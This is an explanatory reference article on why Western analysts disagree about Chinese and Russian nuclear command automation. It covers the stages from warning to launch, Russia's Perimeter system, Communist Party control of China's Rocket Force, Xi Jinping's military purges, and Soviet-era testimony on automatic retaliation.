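# Why Western analysts disagree about Chinese and Russian nuclear automation risk

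## What could be automated in a nuclear force, and what do analysts disagree about?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its nuclear forces. Machines have done part of that work since the 1950s. China and Russia are both modernising their nuclear forces while their militaries adopt artificial intelligence (AI), and Western specialists disagree about where this leads. Some think neither government would ever let a machine order a nuclear strike. Others think fear of a surprise attack could lead one of them to do so. A third group thinks analysts should look for the risk somewhere other than the launch order.

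Western analysts all work from a small public record, because China and Russia keep their nuclear arrangements secret. They disagree partly about that record and partly because "automation" can refer to very different jobs, from detecting an attack to launching a missile.

### From warning to launch

Retaliation has five stages: detection, assessment, decision, transmission of the order, and launch. The boundaries between them are less clear in real systems, but a machine's job and the harm it could cause if it goes wrong differ from stage to stage.

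Detection means picking up the physical signs of an attack. Satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines, radars track objects in flight, and computers turn the raw signals into tracks. An early American example was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment of the late 1950s, a computer network that combined radar data on approaching bombers and directed interceptors towards them. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, counts it as AI by the standards of its day. Newer methods could search far more data, and faster. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) accepts that this might give leaders more time to respond, but warns that a detector can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative).

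Assessment means working out whether an attack is real, where it comes from and how big it is. In September 1983, a partly automated Soviet warning system reported American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Software at this stage could combine satellite, radar and intelligence reports into a single judgment. But nuclear crises are rare, so McDonnell and colleagues expect most of the training data to come from peacetime. They also describe a case in which a headquarters loses contact with several warning sensors, because of either a technical fault or an enemy strike. A program that wrongly reported a strike could prompt a leader to escalate. Simpler programs also had problems with their data. The Soviet Union used one called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out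 of the Loop*, the Soviets fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness.

The decision is whether to retaliate, with what and against what. Software could summarise the situation, draw up options or recommend one. At its most automated, it could apply a fixed rule with no leader present. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science think AI could cut American decision-making from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of a New York Times review of Chinese studies. This is a forecast about a rival, but it gives an idea of the speeds that worry planners. *Automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a problem even while a leader still makes the decision.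 Su and colleagues fear that operators may mistake a program's suggestions for their own judgement.

Transmission carries the order to the people or equipment that will act on it. Machines can speed this up and provide another route when an attack has cut the usual one. Russia's backup system Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, provides such a route with missiles that send out launch orders as they fly over the country. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a more ambitious program that could also work out who has the right to give the order, passing launch authority to the highest-ranking person still alive and in contact with the forces. If this program malfunctioned while other software was sending out orders automatically, an unauthorised launch could follow with little time to stop it.

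Launch is the last stage, and engineers automated parts of it long ago. Podvig (2026) explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that, in the Soviet design, silo missiles that survived an attack would fire on receiving the order from a command missile, without their crews going through the launch procedures. Automation can continue after launch, in flight or under water. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the example of Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

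A state could therefore automate the launch stage completely and still leave the decision to a human. It could also require a human to carry out the launch but rely on software for everything that person knows about the attack.

### Modes and postures

In an *automated* mode, machines gather data and carry out steps, but a person must act before the launch order goes out. In an *automatic* mode, a person switches the system on, and it then sends the order when set conditions hold, without further human action. Not every author keeps to this distinction. Schwartz and Horowitz, for instance, use "automating" nuclear use to mean a system that could launch without further human intervention once turned on.

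The timing of retaliation also matters. *Launch on warning* means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before its warheads land. *Ride-out* means absorbing the attack, then retaliating with what survives. American officials tend to call their launch-on-warning option "launch under attack", a name that Su and colleagues find misleading because the American missiles would leave before any incoming warhead had exploded. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, says the option's purpose is to respond before an attack destroys most of the nuclear force, its command system and even the president. He argues that having the option to delay a response would make everyone safer.

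These postures depend on different parts of the chain. Launch on warning relies entirely on detection and assessment, because no warhead has yet landed to confirm the attack. A state that rides out the attack has far better evidence, but it may have nobody left to act on it. A *decapitation strike* aims to kill the leadership or cut its links to the nuclear forces before it can order retaliation. One remedy is *predelegation*, which gives subordinate officers advance authority to launch under stated conditions. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz note. An automatic mode is much the same remedy, except that a machine replaces the officer.

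### Always and never

All these arrangements are meant to ensure that nuclear weapons always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise. These two demands are in tension, which McDonnell and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Peter Feaver, call the "always/never dilemma".

One of their examples is a weapons store that uses AI to recognise authorised staff. The software could wrongly turn those people away, leaving them unable to carry out a valid order, or wrongly let a stranger in, raising the risk of unauthorised use. A stricter check lets in fewer strangers but turns away more authorised staff. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, finds the same tension in predelegation. Command systems that let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis keep the force ready, but they make nuclear use more likely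 even if neither side crosses an established red line.

Automation can serve either demand. A program does not panic, and it can block an order that lacks the right code, but it will also carry out a mistaken order as promptly as a correct one. Podvig recounts an episode from a book by Valery Yarynich in which the command centre of the Soviet missile forces mistakenly sent out a preliminary command, the leadership's signal that enables a later launch order. One missile division went through the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the command as an error. Their doubt was a safeguard by the "never" standard but a weakness by the "always" standard, because in a real attack it could have delayed the retaliation.

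### Capability, practice and risk

Arguments about nuclear automation often conflate three questions: whether a state has a capability, whether its forces use it, and whether using it makes nuclear war more likely.

Analysts differ widely on Perimeter. Victor Khalin, a retired major general who helped upgrade a Russian command bunker after 2005, has written that the system can work in both automated and automatic mode. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, Khodorkovsky (2026) presents this as a change that could now let retaliation go ahead without a final human decision, once someone has activated the relevant mode. Podvig replies to such readings that the capability already existed in the 1980s. Both claims are about what the system can do. As for how the system was run, Podvig cites a Soviet document showing that it did not operate in automatic mode at the time. The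 document includes a complaint that a proposal to allow automatic mode was getting too little attention, and even that proposal would have made the switch only in a crisis. Though good evidence of Soviet practice, the document is much weaker evidence of how Russia runs the system today.

Analysts also disagree about whether an automatic mode makes war more likely. In 2019 the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system because new weapons leave so little time to retaliate. They reasoned that an enemy sure of retaliation would have less reason to strike. In an exchange that McDonnell and colleagues summarise, Luke O'Brien replied that letting AI make the decision would probably end in disaster, since fighting could destroy its sensors early and leave it short of data.

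They may both be right, because they have different kinds of escalation in mind. SIPRI distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a state fails to foresee that its actions will escalate a conflict, and from accidental escalation, which results from mistakes or unauthorised acts. An automatic mode might make a deliberate first strike less attractive but an accident more likely. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, ties the degree of risk to the role of humans, how far an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence.

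### Three views of China and Russia

Forecasts about the two countries fall roughly into three positions. The labels are this reference's own, and many authors combine the views.

The *restraint view* is that political control and military caution will keep launch decisions in human hands. Its most confident recent statement is *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. It argues that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to give up consequential decisions. In China, the commentary notes, the authority to launch rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, in which nuclear decision-making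 never appeared. This is limited evidence, since a military would be unlikely to advertise such a project. James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear risk, similarly judged in 2022 that AI was unlikely to have a material impact on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

The *pressure view* is that fear of a first strike and lack of time push China or Russia towards automating retaliation. An article in War on the Rocks, an American security-policy site, names Russia as a country that could automate nuclear use and cites the Soviet precedent. Su and colleagues add another motive, the fear of falling behind a rival's AI. Lowther and McGiffin still make the fullest case for the time-pressure argument, but they were writing about American forces, so applying it to Russia or China means reasoning by analogy.

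Schwartz and Horowitz reach a similar worry by studying coercion. A leader's threat of nuclear war may not be believed, because carrying it out would be ruinous. A program would carry it out regardless, unless it was designed to weigh the consequences, so switching one on could make the threat more credible. They tested the idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to interfere. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. Automation strengthened the threats further in all three studies, though not consistently. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that nuclear-armed states may have incentives to automate parts of command and control, but stress that this is no reason to do it. Because the experiments tested how the targets of a threat react, they do not show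 that Russian or Chinese leaders see the same advantage or would accept the loss of control that comes with automation.

The *warning-stage view* is that the main danger lies in automating the detection and assessment of an attack, whoever gives the launch order. In September 2026, Podvig described an operator who must turn a key when a red light comes on. He suggested that if this rule is fixed in advance, it may matter little whether the operator turns the key or the signal goes straight to the circuit. For Podvig, the step to watch in Russia comes earlier, when someone assesses the warning data and issues the preliminary command. Machines already do part of that work, and people who respond to them mechanically may add little by being present. Su and colleagues share some of this concern, warning that more automation in early warning and command systems could raise the risk of inadvertent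 nuclear use.

In the Yarynich episode, though, the officers who received the faulty command caught the error, which suggests that people late in the chain can still make a difference when they have room to doubt. Podvig himself cites them as an example of operators acting reasonably.

The restraint and pressure views make opposite forecasts about whether states will hand the launch order to a machine. The warning-stage view is mainly about which event matters, so an analyst can hold it alongside either of the others. The AI Frontiers commentary draws on more than one view. It rules out machine launch but warns that AI-enabled hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a human decision to less than ten minutes.

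### What nobody disputes

Both countries already use automation in NC3. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, traces it to the Cold War and describes the older systems as rule-based, meaning that they follow instructions people wrote, whereas most current AI learns patterns from data. Russia's use is better documented. McDonnell and colleagues list early warning, missile defence and command and control among the areas where Moscow has studied or used automation, but they found very little in authoritative sources about AI in China's own nuclear operations. The claim about China relies on general accounts such as Saltini's and on outside descriptions of a growing network of warning radars and satellites.

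No public document shows either state running an AI system that makes the launch decision, and the evidence that came out in the autumn of 2026 has not changed this. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to trace a huge upgrade of the bunker Khalin worked on, including the purchase of more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. These purchases do not show whether a person or a machine gives the launch order. Khalin's automatic mode, as Podvig describes it, applies a set of conditions that Soviet engineers could implement in the 1980s without modern AI. On the Chinese side, the studies that Stanciuc describes are mainly about the fear that American AI will find and help destroy China's missiles. China is also testing AI to help its own missiles get past defences, but that software would operate after the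 order to fire.

Secrecy limits what this silence can prove, but it is stronger evidence against some systems than others. A machine meant to frighten an adversary, as in the Schwartz and Horowitz scenario, is useless unless the adversary knows about it, whereas one meant only to guarantee retaliation could stay hidden for years.

Official promises to keep humans in control are incomplete. In June 2025, SIPRI counted just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states as having explicitly promised to keep human control over nuclear use. They included China, which did so in a 2024 statement by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observed in November 2026 that governments find it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing one.

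## Would the Chinese Communist Party let a machine into its nuclear chain of command?

Analysts who expect China to show restraint rely mainly on an argument about the Communist Party, and they need not take Beijing's promises at face value. The Party keeps nuclear weapons under tighter central control than the rest of the armed forces, so they argue that it would never let a machine order a launch. But a leader who distrusts his soldiers might also find a machine appealing, and analysts disagree about whether that distrust would make him more or less willing to use one.

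### Who can order a launch

The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, which is chaired by Xi Jinping, the Party's leader. AI Frontiers claims that only the chairman can order a nuclear launch, citing the "chairman responsibility system", which gives him authority over the military. Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, also thought that in all likelihood only Xi could authorise one. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, describes a more collective process, in which the commission's top officers and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, must authorise both putting nuclear weapons on alert and using them.

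China has not published the legal framework for ordering a nuclear launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether Xi needs anyone's agreement. This matters for automation because one man could set the conditions for a programmed launch by himself, whereas a committee would have to agree on them and on giving up a power its members share.

The Rocket Force, known until 2016 as the Second Artillery, operates the land-based missiles. Other services receive their operational orders through regional theatre commands, but the commission has commanded the missile force directly since it issued regulations in 1967. Cunningham expects a launch order to pass from the commission to its joint operations centre, then to Rocket Force headquarters in Beijing, and down through bases, brigades and battalions to the launch companies. When she wrote, the force stored its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime,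 in a central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province. The warheads could leave only when the commission and the Politburo raised the alert level.

*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) adds that China is modernising this system to suit its newer land- and submarine-based missiles. It cites a 2024 report on Chinese nuclear command and control from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre at the US Air Force's Air University.

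The Party also has political commissars inside the army. They enforce ideological orthodoxy and have the same authority as the commanders they serve beside, according to The Washington Times's (2025) account of a study by Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army officer and former attaché in Beijing.

### From Party control to human launch

Analysts who expect restraint reason that the Party fears losing control of the army, so it keeps authority at the top and will not give officers advance permission to launch. They conclude that it will not give a machine that permission either.

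History supports most of this. Cunningham finds that when strict control conflicted with the missile force's chances of surviving an attack, Chinese leaders chose control. Her best example is their practice of storing warheads separately in depots. Once the weapons had technical locks against unauthorised use, separate storage was redundant as a safeguard, and it made the force easier to destroy in a first strike. The leadership kept the practice anyway, and its willingness to accept that risk is better evidence than a speech. This evidence depends on the locks existing, which Cunningham considers likely but cannot confirm. Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with locks in the 1990s and did not get it, so China probably developed its own, had Russian help, or both.

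The example may also be becoming outdated. Logan and Saunders, in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch on Warning Nuclear Posture*, judge that China now has forces it can launch at short notice, although it does not appear to have adopted launch on warning. The leadership may have relaxed its old priority for at least part of the force.

Cunningham found no evidence that Chinese leaders had given anyone authority to launch if they were killed. Kania called delegation to lower levels relatively unlikely "at present". She also found no unambiguous evidence that the PLA had built AI into its nuclear command system or soon would, though she would not have been surprised to see AI take on a greater role later. She thought it hard to tell how the arrangements might change as China automated more of its command system and added submarines and bombers, and she did not claim that the Party would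 refuse a machine on principle.

AI Frontiers is much more confident about the last step, but it treats officers and computer programs as the same kind of rival to an authoritarian leader. The evidence on officers is fairly good, but none of it is directly about programs.

Other recent work reaches a similar conclusion for technical reasons. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts have fairly low trust in AI for nuclear command and stress human intervention, because they worry about unexplainable errors, compromised data and rushed decisions. In 2021 a writer in the PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, cited the nuclear false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. These objections would weaken if the technology became reliable, whereas the Party's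 motive would not.

Centralisation could even silence some of the people who raise such objections. China's nuclear scientists and engineers have argued for restraint in the past, but Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, think the concentration of power around Xi makes it uncertain how much influence these experts still have.

### A machine cannot defect

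If Xi fears that an American strike could kill him and everyone else entitled to order retaliation, he could predelegate launch authority to an officer. But that officer would hold a dangerous power even in peacetime. He might refuse to fire when the time came, fire by mistake, or use his position against Xi in a political struggle. A program has no ambitions and cannot change sides. If Xi worries more about disloyalty than malfunction, he might prefer the program, and the distrust behind the restraint argument would then be a reason to automate.

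With an automatic system, Xi would still have to trust people, including the engineers who wrote the launch conditions, the technicians who maintained the sensors and whoever guarded the switch. Sabotage in software might be harder to notice than a disobedient general. He would also give up some discretion, since the system could launch when he would have preferred to wait. He could limit that loss by leaving the system off until a crisis, but that is also when he would most want to keep his discretion.

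China has ways of surviving a strike that require neither predelegation nor an automatic launch. Cunningham describes reserve and rear command posts, staffed when the alert level rises, and several separate means of communication. If all of those fail, officers can carry orders to the missile units in person. These measures work as long as someone with the authority to give an order survives, so an automatic mode would add anything only if everyone with that authority were dead.

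The Soviet Union faced a similar choice under its own Communist Party. Kania notes that accounts of Perimeter differ, but in her version the Party allowed a great deal of automation without removing people from the system.

Submarines make the problem harder because nobody can hand-deliver an order to a submerged boat. Cunningham thinks China's leaders may therefore have to consider predelegation at sea. They must decide whether the boats carry nuclear weapons in peacetime and what a crew should do if it loses contact with Beijing. A machine would not obviously solve this, because a program on board would be as cut off as the crew, and one on shore could help only if its signal reached the boat.

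Neither Kania nor Cunningham reports anyone in China proposing an automatic launch system as a remedy for disloyal officers. The argument that the Party might adopt one is a deduction from what a distrustful leader might want. The restraint argument also relies on deduction when it moves from officers to machines, but that step at least follows a long record of refusing to delegate.

### The purges

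On 24 January 2026 China announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, its most senior uniformed officer, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department. That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the military's anti-corruption chief, on a commission that had seven members in 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated*. Dozens of senior officers have been investigated or prosecuted since early 2023, according to *Xi Jinping, the Chinese Military and the Struggle for Power*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA. The purge also came close to the nuclear chain of command, because Liu's department runs the joint operations centre through which Cunningham expects a launch order to pass.

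Analysts who expect restraint see Xi as concentrating power in his own hands. The Institute for the Study of War describes the Central Military Commission as having become an extension of his will. A leader who has gone to such lengths to avoid sharing authority seems unlikely to give it to software, and if he doubts an officer, it is simpler to remove him.

But it is also unclear whom Xi could now trust with predelegated authority. Zhang Youxia was supposedly one of his closest confidants. According to Semafor's *China's top general is ousted as Xi ramps up crackdown* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that Zhang was accused of giving Washington data on China's nuclear weapons. If Xi believed that, he would have good reason to fear defection at the top of the nuclear chain of command. The accusation is weak evidence, however. *When Loyalty Becomes Liability*, from the Swedish policy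 institute ISDP, calls it unsubstantiated and interprets the official language as a sign of a political judgement, perhaps over failures to meet Xi's timetables.

The purges do little to settle the argument, because both sides already assume that Xi distrusts his officers. He could have removed the same generals whether he planned to appoint more loyal ones or to order an automatic system. The purges may make some kind of backup more valuable, since fewer people on the commission could take over if Xi died. Yet he can fill the empty seats whenever he likes, and anyone he asked to build an automatic system would belong to the same military establishment he has been purging.

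Xi might also respond to distrust by supervising his officers more closely. Saunders (2026) notes in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* that many analysts assume a tacit bargain in which the Party grants the PLA some autonomy. A leader who no longer accepted that bargain would want to know what his units were doing. Machines are well suited to such monitoring, and China already uses them for it. Cunningham writes that by the early 2000s, distant commanders could watch launch preparations over live video and audio.

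### Do commissars slow the machines down?

Wortzel has a more practical reason to think that Party control hinders AI. He argues that rapid joint operations are harder when commissars and commanders share power, and that the problem will grow as AI systems require quick decisions from people far from headquarters. He draws on the PLA's own writings, which he reads as revealing the same weakness.

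This is plausible for drones and conventional strikes, where local commanders may have to make many decisions quickly. It applies poorly to nuclear weapons, because there is a single launch decision, made at the top, and headquarters can send an order straight to a launch company, bypassing the levels between. Wortzel himself separates the two, contrasting Xi's agreement to keep AI out of nuclear control with what he sees as an aggressive push for AI at the tactical level. He worries that an adversary in a crisis could misjudge which systems humans were running.

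The commissars have not solved the Party's trust problem either. The purged officers included Admiral Miao Hua, the military's senior political commissar and a member of the Central Military Commission.

### Where Party control favours automation

The arguments so far concern the decision to launch. For decades, the Party's desire for control has been compatible with automating how orders are transmitted. After 1973 the military leadership chose the Second Artillery to develop an automated command system for eventual use across the PLA. The engineers first had to deal with unreliable computers and the difficulty of entering Chinese characters. During a missile test in October 1985, they tried a microcomputer that relayed the commander's spoken instructions as Chinese text. By about 1998 all Second Artillery units had an automated system that carried orders, combined intelligence and monitored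 launches. It also let leaders skip levels in the chain of command, so Beijing kept its authority and could reach the missile forces more directly.

Party control gives little reason to resist AI in detection and assessment either. Kania found that weaknesses in China's early warning appeared to be driving interest in AI, including research on sorting satellite data. She also found that the Chinese military seemed less concerned about false positives than the American and Russian militaries, and had less experience of them. Its strategists worried more about missing a real attack. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, likewise found authors mainly concerned with false negatives. Jamestown also reports that a director at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control.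 It is hard to say how much this matters without knowing which measures he removed, but it suggests that tight control does not always take priority over speed.

On decision support, Kania cited credible reporting that the navy would give its nuclear submarines an AI system to reduce the commanding officer's mental workload. Yuan lists decision-support software among the PLA's current priorities, but notes that there is little public information about AI in the nuclear forces. SIPRI (2026) finds that China has not officially made its posture on this clear, but concludes from official and secondary sources that AI is enhancing Chinese command, intelligence and surveillance.

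An adviser, human or machine, does not formally take any authority from Xi. Mennesson and Harjani make a related point about his 2024 statement with Biden, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not cover AI elsewhere in the command system.

The warning-stage view's strongest case against China's arrangements is that fear of Xi could discourage the human checking that is supposed to make human control useful. The Modern War Institute at West Point explains that automation bias tends to grow as a system becomes more reliable, and that it can persist even when there are signs the machine is wrong. The Institute for the Study of War warns separately that the purges could leave Xi surrounded by sycophants. An officer who doubted a computer's warning might then have to contradict both the computer and a leader who believed it.

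### What would the Party do in a crisis?

Cunningham knows of only one occasion on which China put its nuclear missile force on alert. Moscow made nuclear threats in 1969 after fighting on the Sino-Soviet border. On 17 October, Marshal Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, put the PLA on alert and dispersed China's leaders around the country. The alert included the new missile units, but there is little reliable information about their role or Lin's intentions. The scholar Wu Riqiang notes that the force was very weak and that its DF-2 missile could not reach a Soviet city.

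Someone who expects restraint could argue that an episode like this would teach the Party to keep even alert orders in as few hands as possible. Someone who expects pressure to prevail over restraint could argue that a backup system would look attractive when leaders were scattered and, by some accounts, Soviet jamming had cut off front-line units from their superiors. But the jamming probably did not affect the nuclear units, and China had no automated command system to turn to. The episode is also a poor guide to Xi because it took place during the Cultural Revolution, when China had a different leader and a tiny arsenal.

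Training provides more recent but limited evidence. Missile crews practise living underground for long periods with rationed food and water, presumably to simulate riding out a nuclear attack. That fits a plan in which people survive and then await orders. However, Cunningham also cites media reports of units postponing exercises until the weather was good or their best personnel were available. Outsiders learn very little about how the leadership would behave even from realistic drills, because these test the crews.

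Much could therefore depend on Xi's temperament. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that leaders of personalist regimes are freer to act on their biases, such as overconfidence, because institutions constrain them less. An overconfident leader might insist on deciding everything himself, or he might trust too much in a system he had ordered built. The essay is mainly about newer nuclear powers, so it applies to China only by analogy. There is also no public record of Xi handling a nuclear alert.

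## Does fear of losing its leadership push Russia towards automatic retaliation?

Russia inherited a command system meant to retaliate after the country's leaders are dead, and China is not known to have one. Soviet engineers built the Russian system late in the Cold War, when Moscow feared an American decapitation strike. Analysts who hold the pressure view think the same fear could lead Russia to remove the last officers from the system and leave the launch order to a machine. Others reply that those officers, in their bunkers and aircraft, already give the leadership enough assurance that Russia would retaliate.

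### The fear, then and now

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes a December 1992 interview with Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces. Korobushin, who had been responsible for the force's control systems, told the American interviewer that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he had firmly believed the United States was able and willing to strike first. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Defence Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, joined them and said his department had regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. He was especially worried by the Pershing II, an American missile based in western Europe. It could not reach most Soviet missiles, so he concluded that its only possible target was the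 leadership in Moscow.

Press accounts of Presidential Directive 59, a White House statement of nuclear strategy, also suggested that the United States would aim at Soviet leaders and command posts early in a war. When the interviewer asked whether the directive had influenced the General Staff, Korobushin said yes, but added that such attacks would have been futile because Dead Hand would have launched every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. This is unusually direct testimony that Soviet officers saw the system as an answer to decapitation. However, it comes from an interviewer's notes, and Korobushin had an interest in telling an American that the American plan would have failed.

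This fear has persisted since the Soviet era. CNA (2025), an American defence research organisation, finds that the war in Ukraine has amplified Russia's old anxieties. Russian military thinkers still expect a war with NATO to open with a massed attack from the air and space, including decapitation strikes on the national command system and the nuclear forces. They worry most about Prompt Global Strike, an American programme for hitting targets anywhere in the world within an hour with conventional weapons, followed by American missile defence. Losses in Ukraine have also made them feel weaker against NATO's conventional forces.

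More recently, some Russian writers have come to fear that AI-equipped drones could hunt for nuclear forces and command sites, according to the European Leadership Network's survey of Russian publications, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023).

The main Russian responses that CNA reports are controlling escalation, threatening unacceptable damage and investing in missiles that can get past American defences. Automatic launch is not among them. This doesn't rule it out, but it does mean there is much better evidence that Russia fears losing its leadership than that it favours any particular response to that fear.

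### From warning to launch, step by step

Podvig outlined the retaliation procedure in September 2026, and an earlier book of his covers it at greater length in a chapter called *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Very little about the system was public when the book came out, so the chapter relies on a few published reports, above all a 1995 book by the American analyst Bruce Blair. After a surprise attack, the steps would be roughly these:

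1. **Detection.** Satellites pick up missile launches and radars confirm them. The warning system sends a "missile attack" signal to the General Staff, where duty officers judge whether it is credible. If there are enough signs of an attack, the signal may go to the highest levels automatically, before those officers have confirmed it.
2. **Preliminary command.** The president, as supreme commander, consults the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff over a special communications network. He then decides whether to issue the preliminary command, which connects the system so that it can carry a launch order. Probably at the same time, he authorises the command posts to retaliate without him under set conditions.
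3. **Loss of contact.** A president who survives can give the launch order himself. Otherwise, equipment at the command posts must confirm that they have lost contact with him.
4. **Nuclear explosions.** Sensors, including seismic ones, must record nuclear explosions on Russian territory.
5. **Launch order.** Officers at the central command post or a reserve post send the order, using the post's own codes.
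6. **Command missiles.** If the normal links are down, Perimeter's missiles take off and broadcast the order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Bombers and submarines can probably receive the signal too.
7. **Launch.** Silo missiles that have survived fire when they receive the signal, with no action by their crews.

People assess the warning first, and a launch then requires two more human acts, the president's preliminary command and an order from a surviving command post. An automatic mode would remove only the command post's order. The president would still have to give the preliminary command, but if the forces were already on high alert, he could give it without a warning signal, long before any missile was in the air. In that case, the last human decision would be made during the crisis, based on a guess about what the enemy was going to do.

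According to Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s, the order to retaliate could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on the territory of the country under attack. He wrote this in a copy of Podvig's book, and Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), published two of his comments. Podvig thinks this condition took a good deal of pressure off the leadership, because leaders who feared decapitation could issue the reversible preliminary command and then wait for proof of an attack. He adds that the system could probably have withstood an accidental launch of a few missiles without firing back. He sees no reason why the principles would have changed since, but says outsiders don't know.

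The original plan for Perimeter was more dangerous. The leadership could have activated the command station in advance, and the command missiles would then have launched by themselves if no order to stop arrived within a certain time. The planners rejected this version because they might not have been able to stop the process once it was running. According to the chapter, all indications are that the Soviet Union never deployed Perimeter in that form.

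Korobushin's testimony is hard to reconcile with this. He told Hines and colleagues that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command missiles, with no need for anyone to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was not on and was to be activated only in a crisis. Podvig's wording has varied. In 2006 he wrote that Perimeter had no automatic response, but in 2026 he wrote that the capability had existed in the 1980s, though the system did not operate that way.

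These accounts are consistent if Perimeter had an automatic function that the leadership normally left off, but not if it lacked the function altogether. There is too little public evidence to determine which is true. Korobushin was in a position to know, but he switched between "we have" and "would have been" when describing the system, and the record of what he said is a summary.

They all agree that someone at the top would have to switch an automatic system on, and would do so only in a crisis. How reassuring this is depends on what counts as a crisis, and Kataev's department thought it was in one for several years.

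### Belyakov's complaint

Podvig's claim that the Soviet system did not run in automatic mode relies on an internal memorandum from 1985. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's Military Industry Department, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was not getting enough attention. He called the idea extremely important militarily and politically, and added in brackets that it should come "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). He points out that Belyakov had avoided the mistake made in the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but keeps it secret, so it can't deter anyone.

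The memorandum is strong evidence that the Soviet Union had no fully automatic system in service in 1985. Belyakov's department dealt with the arms industry, so he would hardly have asked for a system that already existed. But the memorandum does not cover later years. Korobushin gave his interview seven years after it was written, so the two men could both be right if engineers added an automatic function in between. Podvig thinks the Soviet Union never built the system Belyakov wanted, but a document from 1985 is not enough to support that conclusion.

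It is also unclear why the proposal had been neglected. Generals and ministers may have been appalled by it, which would support the restraint view, but they may also have found it too expensive or thought their command posts were good enough. Belyakov complains of inattention rather than a refusal on principle.

The memorandum also gives the pressure view some support. At a time of acute fear, Belyakov, a senior Soviet Party official, wanted a machine to guarantee retaliation. His complaint that the machine was taking too long complicates the argument, which analysts make about China, that a Communist Party's desire for control will keep machines away from the launch order. He may have seen no conflict between the machine and Party control, because his system would have stayed off until the leadership turned it on.

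### Would an automatic mode add anything?

Soviet leaders made decapitation more dangerous by giving so few people the authority to launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* points out that such a centralised system might be unable to retaliate if it lost its central command post and top leaders. According to the pressure argument, a government in this position will never feel quite safe. Each new American weapon that could reach its leaders would make it want a firmer guarantee of retaliation, and automatic launch is the firmest guarantee possible.

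The counterargument is that Moscow has spent fifty years developing other ways to guarantee retaliation. One is the nuclear "suitcase", a portable terminal that travels with the leader and makes it easier for him to act in time. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, has written that the Soviet suitcase was a response to short missile flight times and fear of a surprise attack. According to his account, summarised in Russian Defense Policy's *Kavkaz, Perimeter, and ‘Dead Hand’*, Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union in 1984 and 1985, was the first leader to have the suitcase with him.

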